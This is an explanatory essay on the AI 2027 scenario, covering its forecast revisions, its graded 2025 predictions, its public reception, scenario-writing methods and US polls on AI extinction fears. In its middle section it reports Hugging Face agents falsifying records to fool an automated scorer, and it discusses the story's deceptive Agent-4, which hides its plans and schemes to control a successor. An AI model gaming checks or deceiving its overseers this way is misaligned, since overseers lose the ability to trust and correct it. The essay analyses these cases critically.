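In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in their code that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. If the progress multiplier was 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the code should have used 1.87 at the halfway point, but it used 3.06. The bug made the median forecast about nine months too early.

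The critique seriously weakens the claim that the model derived a date, but it does much less to weaken the claim that a superhuman coder could arrive within a few years. Even the plain curve reaches Lifland's very demanding threshold in 2031, and METR's measurements have risen quickly since. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, which is at least four doublings in little more than a year. These figures don't settle the argument about the curve, because a steady doubling time of three or four months would also fit them.

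### How their dates moved

By the time AI 2027 came out, none of the authors had 2027 as his median, the date he thought equally likely to be too early or too late. The story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, after he had allowed for things the models left out, and his 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

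At the end of 2025, *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2025) replaced the old models with one that put the full automation of coding three to five years later. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The bug had exaggerated this same speedup. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a post to correct misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed.

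Lifland's own estimate changed by less than the difference between the models. By February 2026 he expected full coding automation in the early 2030s, not much later than he had estimated ten months before. Kokotajlo's median was 2029.

They then moved their forecast dates earlier again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

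### Grading the first year

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with what happened in 2025. It concluded that progress on quantitative metrics had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
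| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The most obvious miss was the coding score, which rose from 72% to 74.5% when AI 2027 had forecast 85%. Computing power mostly kept up with the forecast, though Lifland and Kokotajlo doubt that anyone did a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

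The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged the results within each category, such as revenue or computing power. A simple average of all 15 predictions would have been 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do. They graded their own work, which is a reason for caution, but they chose the method that gave the lower figure.

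They also admitted that a graph they had published contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace their original model implied for reaching a superhuman coder in March 2027. The graph therefore made progress look well behind the model when it was slightly ahead.

AI's help with research also fell short of the forecast, mainly because AI 2027 overestimated how much AI was helping at the start. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 coding tools, experienced programmers took longer when they could use the tools. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog says that AI's help did grow significantly during 2025, from a lower base than AI 2027 had assumed, so the grade may be unfairly harsh.

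If everything continued at 65% of the story's pace, an event set 32 months after publication would happen after 49 months. The rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### What 2026 adds

Later scores have been informal. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog posted an estimate from GPT-5.4 Pro that progress in March 2026 was at 70% of AI 2027's pace, with a range of 60–80%. A single chatbot answer is weak evidence. The measures that Lifland and Kokotajlo said they would watch in 2026 are more useful.

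In AI 2027, the leading company reaches a revenue rate of $55 billion a year and a value of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, a rate of about $67 billion a year, which is already above the forecast. Its value at the close of its first day's trading was about $1.75 trillion, still well below the forecast.

The story's timeline also implies that AI will have an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Nobody can check this properly with METR's current tasks, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Lifland and Kokotajlo had warned that this would become a problem.

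The corresponding figure for AI's effect on research is a multiplier of 1.9 by the end of the year. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported a median doubling of their coding speed, but faster coding doesn't shorten the wait for experiments, so the effect on research as a whole would be smaller. Claude led 26% of research and development in August, but that share isn't a multiplier either.

### The part nobody has tested

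AI 2027 expresses more confidence about the years through 2026 than about later years, because its forecasts for the earlier period could extend existing trends in computing power, methods and test scores. From 2027, the story depends on AI greatly accelerating its own development. A good record so far therefore mostly shows that the forecast extended the trends well, or somewhat too steeply. Someone who expects a shortage of chips or real-world data to slow progress could have made much the same predictions for 2025.

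There is even less evidence about alignment. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's post pointed out that they could rigorously grade forecasts of revenue and test scores, but not the claim that a model is aligned, because there is no agreed way to measure alignment. The Hugging Face agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer, much as Agent-3 covers up its failures. But they didn't plan over several months to make a future model loyal to them, as Agent-4 does, and the race ending requires something like that.

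The extinction ending also requires governments to hand over their weapons and factories to AI, rival AIs to make a deal and keep it, and a biological attack to leave so few survivors that drones can find them all. The grading didn't test any of these steps, so the accuracy of the revenue forecast is no reason to think them more likely.

The race ending depends partly on people being unable to read Agent-4's reasoning, which helps it hide its plans. This condition will be easier to check. AI 2027 says its story would be considerably more hopeful if the first AIs to automate research still thought honestly and mostly in English. In the story, OpenBrain gives up readable reasoning in March 2027. In July 2026, the investigators of the Hugging Face breach could still read the agents' reasoning.

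## What do scenarios such as AI 2027 do to public debate?

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks. Another 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander discuss it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Kokotajlo also appeared on the New York Times' *Hard Fork* and on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI.

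Videos brought the AI 2027 story to a much larger audience. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and makes films about AI risk, spent about $160,000 on its version, including staff time, and expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The video had 8.9 million views by December 2025, and 80,000 Hours later announced that it had passed 10 million. The average view covered only 29% of the video, so at most about three in ten views could have reached the end. The BBC World Service made its own version, which was also unusually popular for its channel.

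The best-known reader of AI 2027 is US Vice President J.D. Vance, who wins the 2028 presidential election in the scenario. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China kept going, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

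People who worry about extinction disagree about whether AI 2027 succeeded with Vice President Vance. Some think it failed because, in an interview soon after reading it, he immediately brought up the race with China. Others reply that American officials had seen new technology as a contest with China for a decade, so it was progress for him to treat a pause as an open question. The interview fits both views, since nobody knows what Vance would have said before he read AI 2027.

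### How readers took it

Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), that the most common misunderstanding of AI 2027 is that its authors were sure of their story, though he said most readers don't make this mistake. The title encouraged the misunderstanding because it names a year that was nobody's median when the story came out.

When Kokotajlo later gave longer estimates, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated this as a failed prediction. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled. Marcus also complained that the story served as "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic and had shaped American AI policy, but he gave no example of a decision that depended on it.

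A story can reasonably run faster than its writers expect events to go. Suppose a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, and any of them would slow AI down. A writer who always picks the most likely next event leaves out all three, because each one probably won't happen. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so the most likely single path is faster than the typical one.

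Far more people have seen the title "AI 2027" than the range of dates behind it. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo told a reader, correctly, that the group had always given a range. The reader replied that 2027 had still become the group's "claim to fame" and suggested putting a tracker on the front page to show how the forecast was changing.

Some sceptics do not care about the scenario's dates. *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a blog post, describes the whole story as unlikely but its main elements as individually plausible. It suggests adding 20 years to the timeline and asks whether that makes anyone feel much better.

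Some readers also took the story as a warning about China. Kokotajlo meant the race between OpenBrain and its Chinese rival to look dangerous, but a reader can just as easily conclude that America has to win it. Viewers of the 80,000 Hours video complained about this framing. The plot partly explains the reading, because a rivalry between two countries is much easier to follow than the question of what a training method rewards.

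Kokotajlo told Sun that he worried about this too. He expected companies to use the story to raise money and to say "But China!" when they wanted to cut corners on safety, but he thought they would find other excuses if the story didn't exist. He also said it would be silly to keep quiet about a cliff because the bus driver might accelerate.

The intended lesson is much clearer in the group's next big scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, which delays superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo presents the scenario as a proposal, not a prediction, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) introduction to an interview with him.

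### What a story makes its writer decide

Someone who writes a dated story about an international pause on AI has to say who agrees to it, when, and why they keep their word, details that people can leave out when they only call for a pause.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a problem the group found in an early draft of its own policy scenario. In that draft, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had a superhuman coder. The writers then realised that neither country could check what the other was doing, because much of the technology for checking did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, which also changed the policies they thought most urgent.

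While writing AI 2027, the team found another consequence through role-playing games. In one game, the players asked their AI systems to build reliable lie detectors, which Kokotajlo said the team had not thought about until then. Leaders could ask each other whether they were cheating on a treaty, so treaties became much easier to trust. But the president also used the lie detector to test officials' loyalty, and the game ended in a coup and a countercoup.

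Specific steps also give critics something to attack. Wei Dai, a reader, asked why Agent-4, the story's deceptive AI, does nothing when OpenBrain is about to cut the link between its copies. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out. Neither explanation is in the story. Critics can also bet against a specific forecast, which would be hard to do with the claim that AI poses an existential risk. Diego Basch, another sceptic, bet the group $100 that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028.

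The same precision helps people who disagree. If each writes a short scenario with dates, they can find the year in which their scenarios diverge and later check who was right. Kokotajlo would especially like to read detailed scenarios by optimists at AI companies, but he has had little success so far. A contest for new scenarios drew about 15 entries, most of which he considered poor.

### Why detail can mislead

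Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Each step seems likely, but the chance of all ten happening is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An eleventh such step would lower it to below 9%.

Yet an extra step can make the story feel more probable by supplying a cause or a mental image. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. About 85% judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

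Another of their experiments is closer to AI 2027. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group to estimate the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the first question covered a suspension for any reason, including an invasion. The invasion gave the second group a reason to imagine a suspension happening.

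Later researchers found that far fewer people make this mistake when asked how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each description. A scenario writer could likewise ask readers in how many of 100 possible futures a step occurs. Writers need this check too. The AI Futures Project warns in a footnote that people who have written a scenario in painstaking detail may overestimate its chances, because they find it easier to imagine than the ones they haven't written.

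Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps can also make it seem too unlikely. Marcus gave each of eight conditions in AI 2027 a 5% chance and got 0.0000000039% for the whole story, according to *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*. His calculation treats the conditions as unrelated, but one can make another more likely. For example, if AI greatly speeds up research, much better models become more likely too. If each condition has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the result is about 0.4%, a hundred million times higher.

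Kokotajlo accepts that the chance of exactly this story is "extremely small", but replies that it stands for many similar ones and that what really happens will resemble it in broad outline. If only four of the ten steps affect whether people lose control of AI, and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all four happen is 41%. The other six would settle only details such as the month and the company's name.

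Saying that a scenario stands for many similar ones is a good reply, but it depends on the reader knowing which four steps matter. The AI Futures Project admits that a scenario doesn't show which steps matter or which parts its writers are confident about, though footnotes and supplements can help. Stories in which people stay in control also stand for many similar ones, so the reply doesn't favour either side.

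### What audiences take from a story

Stories change people's minds, but usually only slightly. In 2016 Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard combined the results of dozens of experiments and found that people who had read, heard or watched a story moved towards the beliefs and attitudes in it. The correlations were just under 0.2, which researchers generally consider small.

Calling a story a scenario may do little to weaken its effect on readers' beliefs. In a study published in 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had students read about a psychiatric patient who murders a little girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed the students were, the more their beliefs matched the story, for example about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. It made no clear difference whether the researchers presented the story as fact or fiction.

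The closest comparison for AI 2027 may be *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which climate change freezes the northern hemisphere within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans after its release and found that those who had seen it were more worried about global warming than those who had not. Viewers had chosen to see it, so some may have been more worried before they watched it.

Thomas Lowe and colleagues (2006) studied British viewers before and after the film. They too found that viewers were more concerned afterwards, but also less convinced that climate change would cause extreme events. Many wanted to do something but didn't know what. AI 2027 could have a similarly mixed effect. Someone who watches drones hunt down the last survivors could come away more anxious about AI but also more inclined to think of extinction as something from a film. Commenters on the 80,000 Hours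 video often criticised it as too speculative or alarmist.

The effect may also be short-lived. Interviewing Kokotajlo, Douthat said the report had given him about two hours of dark thoughts before he had to get back to tariffs, the new pope and his children.

There is no well-known experiment on AI 2027. 80,000 Hours tracks views and hours watched for its video about the scenario, but has no good data on who is watching or whether the video changes what they do. A useful test would give one group the story, another a plain essay making the same claims, and a third nothing. It would ask all three about the chance of extinction, a pause in AI development and competition with China, then ask again a month later. The question about China matters because the story might raise support for both safety rules and racing China.

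The video's makers themselves have doubts about how much a story can convey. After two successful story-based films, they felt they had been "circling around the central message", so they made another that goes through the whole argument.

### A scenario that moved the market

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, which publishes a popular finance newsletter, posted "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", co-written with Alap Shah. Written as a memo from June 2028, it describes an economy in which AI has replaced huge numbers of office workers, who then stop spending. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that in the scenario, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38%. The scenario does not involve human extinction.

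The next day the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points. DePorre (2026), a market commentator, called the memo the main reason. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) made a weaker claim, that the fall may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Citrini had described the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction".

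TheStreet Pro pointed out that its writers had been discussing the same fears for some time. Citrini added a specific timeline. But the episode is a poor test of how dates and details affect a familiar worry, because investors were already nervous about AI. An essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer, warning office workers to be afraid, had also been spreading all month, and it eventually had 85 million views, according to Fortune (2026). As with the fall in AI shares in September, these causes can't be separated using one day's prices. Traders may also sell because they expect others to sell, even if they think the story is nonsense.

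Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compares the reaction to Citrini's scenario with the reaction to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which Krugman says caused thousands of Americans to panic. Some historians now think newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic. People may also have exaggerated how much Citrini's scenario frightened the market, because the idea that a story could do so is appealing to repeat.

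### Several futures at once

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI speeds up AI research and whether one developer or many lead.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, began with 25 factors that might shape AI's future and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reliable method of alignment exists. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The researchers threw out the sets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. They then revised the stories with 20 outside experts, including Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

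AI 2027 also branches, but only in October 2027, after AI has begun to transform research, so both of its endings assume something that many critics doubt. In the centre's Plateau scenario, AI agents still struggle with long tasks in 2027, and a company called FrontierAI starts one last enormous training run. In one ending, the new model disappoints, investors leave, and people get used to cheap, useful AI. In the other, the model works well, a rival publishes a similar one, and by early 2028 hackers are using uncensored copies to attack businesses and city governments.

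An official in 2026 who is considering a ban on publishing the most powerful models can learn more from these two endings than from either alone. In the first, freely available models keep prices low and let small communities adapt AI to their own languages, so a ban could do harm and prevent little. In the second, a ban might prevent the attacks. The official has to decide before knowing how the training run will turn out. This difficulty is easy to miss in a single story, because the reader already knows the outcome.

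Each of the ten endings is still a long chain of details, so it is very unlikely to happen exactly as written. But a reader who has read all ten is much less likely to mistake one of them for the forecast.

A set of scenarios can also mislead readers about how likely different futures are. The centre chose not to assign probabilities, so readers might assume that the endings are equally likely. It left out futures where powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse because, it says, misuse matters more for policy, not because those futures are unlikely. Counting the endings would therefore give a distorted picture of the danger. The centre also lists "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely" among its main conclusions, though its method can't support a judgement about probability.

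A set of ten scenarios with different endings doesn't give a film-maker a single story to tell. AI 2027 is better at getting people to think about the subject at all, but a set of scenarios is more useful when someone has to make a decision.

### Testing policies against scenarios

The AI Futures Project wants people who propose AI policies to write a plausible scenario in which their policy makes the world better, a practice it calls "scenario scrutiny". It considers it a serious warning sign if they can't write one.

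For example, many people in Washington want America to reach human-level AI before China. The group quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks what America would do next. If China were a year behind and racing to catch up, the US government could attack Chinese computers, offer to share the technology, or enjoy a year of economic growth and then face the same problem. People who plan only as far as winning haven't chosen among these options.

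A second example is retraining for workers who lose their jobs. Retraining has helped after earlier waves of automation because workers had other jobs to move to. But in a story where AI can do all mental work and is quickly learning to run robots, the writer has to name the jobs people are training for.

The group also tests legal liability, which would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. It applies the policy at the point in AI 2027 where OpenBrain must choose between using an AI it doesn't trust and losing its lead. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice, because nobody could sue the company after it lost control of a superintelligence. The group concedes that liability might work well against other dangers, such as criminals misusing a product. So the test partly measures whether someone believes the AI 2027 story, and a policy can fail it just because its supporters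 expect a different future.

One reader also objected that the group's advice to check whether everyone in a story is following their own interests doesn't work for leaders as unpredictable as Donald Trump. The reply was that a plan may rely on a leader acting against his interests if it gives a reason to expect that. Another reader said that many scenarios assume, without saying so, that somebody has the authority to order a pause and make others obey. This is a fair complaint about a lot of AI policy, and writing out the scene in which someone gives the order is a good way to discover the problem.

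Passing the test doesn't prove that a policy is good. The group compares it to requiring a blueprint from a builder who wants a contract, which lets the client rule out buildings that wouldn't stand up but doesn't show that the builder deserves the job. Unlike builders, a policy's supporters can also invent the conditions their plan will face, such as a future in which China cooperates and alignment turns out to be easy.

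Scenarios written by someone else would remove much of that advantage. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the British government's science office (GO-Science), presents five scenarios built from six major uncertainties. It deliberately leaves out any action by the British government, so that officials can add a proposed policy to each scenario and work out what would change. A supporter of liability could start with the scenario they find least convenient, and an opponent could choose the next one.

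## How many people believe AI could end humanity, and how much does it matter to them?

In polls from September and October 2026, the share of Americans who seemed to fear extinction from AI ranged from 33% to 73%. The pollsters asked different questions, and opinion is unlikely to have changed that much within a month.

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026. 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

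Two weeks earlier, from 13 to 15 September, the London firm Public First had asked 2,064 American adults in an online poll for Politico how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, hence headlines such as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But the share who chose neither of the top two answers was also 63%, so it would be just as accurate to say that most Americans didn't see a significant risk.

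In a poll for Yahoo conducted from 23 to 27 October 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults how likely various predictions were to come true "at some point in the future". For the prediction "AI will destroy humanity", 20% answered very likely and 34% somewhat likely. YouGov gives the total as 53% because of rounding.

Other polls have found less alarm. Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post from 9 to 13 October 2026, and 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

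In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In another poll that May, 61% of respondents believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

| Poll | What people judged | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
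| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| Public First, September 2026 | Risk that AI destroys humanity | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
| Reuters and Ipsos, May 2023 | Whether AI could threaten civilisation | Believe it could | 61% |
| YouGov, October 2025 | Chance that AI will destroy humanity at some point | Very or somewhat likely | 53% |
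| YouGov, April 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
| Public First, September 2026 | Risk that AI destroys humanity | Significant or almost certain | 37% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | High risk | 33% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Chance that humanity goes extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |

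### Why the totals differ

The same person could answer two polls honestly and be counted as worried about AI in one but not the other, depending on the question. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone would probably say they were concerned, and might call the risk moderate, but would not call extinction likely. Five percent was the median answer researchers gave in 2023 to a slightly broader question.

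The highest totals also include many people who gave the mildest answers. Quinnipiac's 73% falls to 38% without those who said "somewhat concerned", and YouGov's 53% falls to 20% without those who said "somewhat likely".

YouGov's question had no deadline, so someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in a thousand years could call it likely. Rethink Priorities (2023) did set deadlines, and they made a big difference. Of the 2,444 American adults it polled in April 2023, 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50 years.

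"Destroy humanity" is also vaguer than "extinction". Some people may take it to mean that AI will ruin what makes life human. In the October 2026 poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. In YouGov's results, 53% said that AI would probably destroy humanity, but only 47% said that its effect on humanity would be mostly negative, so some people either read "destroy humanity" loosely or did not give it much thought.

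### Saying yes to everything

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a survey statement regardless of what it says. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser demonstrated it in the 1970s by splitting a sample at random. About 60% of one half agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of the other half agreed with the reverse. Since the two halves were alike, at least one person in six would apparently have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

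YouGov's list of predictions shows a similar pattern. People judged five of them, and a majority called every one likely:

- AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence (61%).
- AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can (64%).
- AI will help solve problems like cancer and climate change (60%).
- AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it (63%).
- AI will destroy humanity (53%).

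At least 24% of the sample must have called both the first and the fourth likely, because 61% and 63% add up to 124%. Those two answers are hard to reconcile, since AI that never surpasses human intelligence would not seem able to become too intelligent to control. Some of these people may have meant only that both were quite possible, since "somewhat likely" is vague. Others were probably inclined to say yes. If so, the 53% is too high, but the order of the answers still suggests that people found the destruction of humanity the hardest of the five predictions to accept.

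The likely and unlikely answers in this part of the survey add up to 100%, so no one was recorded as unsure. Yet 13% of the same sample said they were not sure when YouGov asked about AI's overall effect on humanity. People who have never considered a subject will often answer anyway. In an American study, George Bishop and colleagues asked people about a fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third gave an opinion. Rethink Priorities warned that polls about AI may record "pseudo-opinions" of this kind.

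One remedy is to make people choose between two opposed statements. In 2025 Gallup asked whether AI was another advance that people would learn to use or something different that "threatens to harm humans and society", and opinion was split. The second statement is much milder than a prediction of extinction, so even a majority for it would not have meant that most people feared extinction.

### Has the fear grown?

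YouGov's 53% in October 2025 and Public First's 63% in September 2026 are not good evidence that the year's warnings frightened more people, because the two polls also differed in pollster, wording and possible answers. Comparing other polls in the same way would suggest that fear rose by six points between The Argument's poll in June 2026 and the ABC poll in October, or fell by 20 points between YouGov's poll and the ABC one.

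Fear of AI fell after 2023 and then rose again in two series of polls, rather than climbing steadily since ChatGPT. YouGov has asked the same question in the same way to similar samples since 2023, so its results can be compared over time. The share of people concerned about AI ending the human race fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, when YouGov questioned 1,110 adults, as MarketingProfs reported. It then rose during 2025. Gallup (2026) found a similar pattern with a more general question. The share who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

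The news may explain part of the pattern in these polls. YouGov's first poll came within weeks of the open letter calling for a pause, and Public First began its interviews the day after Dario Amodei's essay came out. People tend to answer from whatever comes to mind first, and in those weeks that was often a warning about AI. By 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults covered in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A poll taken in such a week may not show what the same people will think months later.

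Two pollsters each asked the same question before and after the September warnings, and neither found much change. Quinnipiac University reported that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, a difference that chance alone can easily produce in samples of about this size. Neither question mentioned extinction, so both polls could have missed a rise in that fear.

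Nearly all of these figures come from the United States, where people are unusually worried about AI. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited. The figure was 50% in the United States and Italy, and only 16% in South Korea. Pew did not ask about extinction, but its results are a good reason not to assume that American figures apply worldwide.

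### Where AI ranks

Jain's poll is the most useful one here because the same voters said both what they expected and what mattered to them. Of all voters polled, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but did not choose AI as one of those issues.

That leaves about 2% who did both. So about 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of other voters. This comparison is rough because the published figures are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to have had almost no effect on how voters ranked AI. The poll was taken before the Hugging Face breach and the September warnings, so AI may rank higher now.

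Some of these voters were probably just agreeing with a pollster. Others may believe it but see nothing they can do about it. When an Associated Press reporter asked Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, about AI, he brought up the film *Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

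Many people share his priorities. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs and 54% of it increasing economic inequality, compared with 33% for extinction. Fear for jobs has also grown. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63% of voters in a Fox News poll said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps.

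More Americans worry about human misuse of AI than about AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac found in September that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll of 2,051 adults that same month, also found that misuse was the more common concern. Someone who worries that terrorists will use AI to make a virus may tell a pollster that AI threatens human survival without accepting any of Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments about misaligned goals.

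More people see nuclear war than AI as a likely cause of human extinction. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let respondents pick up to three likely causes. Nuclear war was chosen by 55%, climate change by 34%, and a pandemic by 26%.

Data centres are the part of AI that has most visibly moved people to act. In October 2026, 72% opposed building one in their own community. Opponents mostly give practical reasons. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed a local data centre, and of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use (Texas Scorecard, 2026). Leaders in Connecticut and New York have approved moratoriums or spoken out against construction, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026).

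WSHU also reports that nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI. This is weak evidence that the issue matters much to them, because the question mentioned nothing else about the candidate. Real candidates also have positions on taxes, abortion and immigration, and a voter who likes the guardrails may still choose the opponent.

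Meanwhile, people keep using AI. In YouGov's 2025 survey for Yahoo, 58% of adults had tried a chatbot, and 85% of those had found it helpful. By 2026, 67% were using AI at least a few times a month, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. This doesn't prove that their fears are insincere, because one person who gives up ChatGPT makes no noticeable difference to the risk of extinction, just as one person who stops flying doesn't noticeably affect the climate.

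### Who worries most

Democrats worry somewhat more than Republicans, though the gap depends on the question. In the Public First poll, 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while another 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters saw a significant risk. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. When YouGov asked whether "a technology" might end the human race, without naming AI, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned, so part of the difference may come from views of technology in general.

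Young adults are more negative about AI than older ones. Among people under 30, 65% call it bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Gallup found that attitudes had become less favorable most sharply among the young. These questions were about AI as a whole, and a 25-year-old looking for a first job has reasons to dislike it that are unrelated to extinction.

There is less evidence about differences between men and women. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) singles out women and Democrats as supporters of caution, but majorities of every group wanted it.

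Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to make people less worried. In YouGov's poll of late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% of all adults. Respondents rated their own knowledge, though, and someone who reads a lot of frightening articles might rate theirs highly. In YouGov's survey about technology in general, people who had worked in the industry were about as worried as everyone else (43% compared with 41%).

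### Stop, pause or slow down

Large majorities want more caution, but support for a pause is closer to half. Public First found that 48% supported pausing AI development, 31% supported continuing it and 22% didn't know. Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%.

When Quinnipiac offered four choices instead, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who would choose a pause over no change probably prefer a milder option when offered one. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

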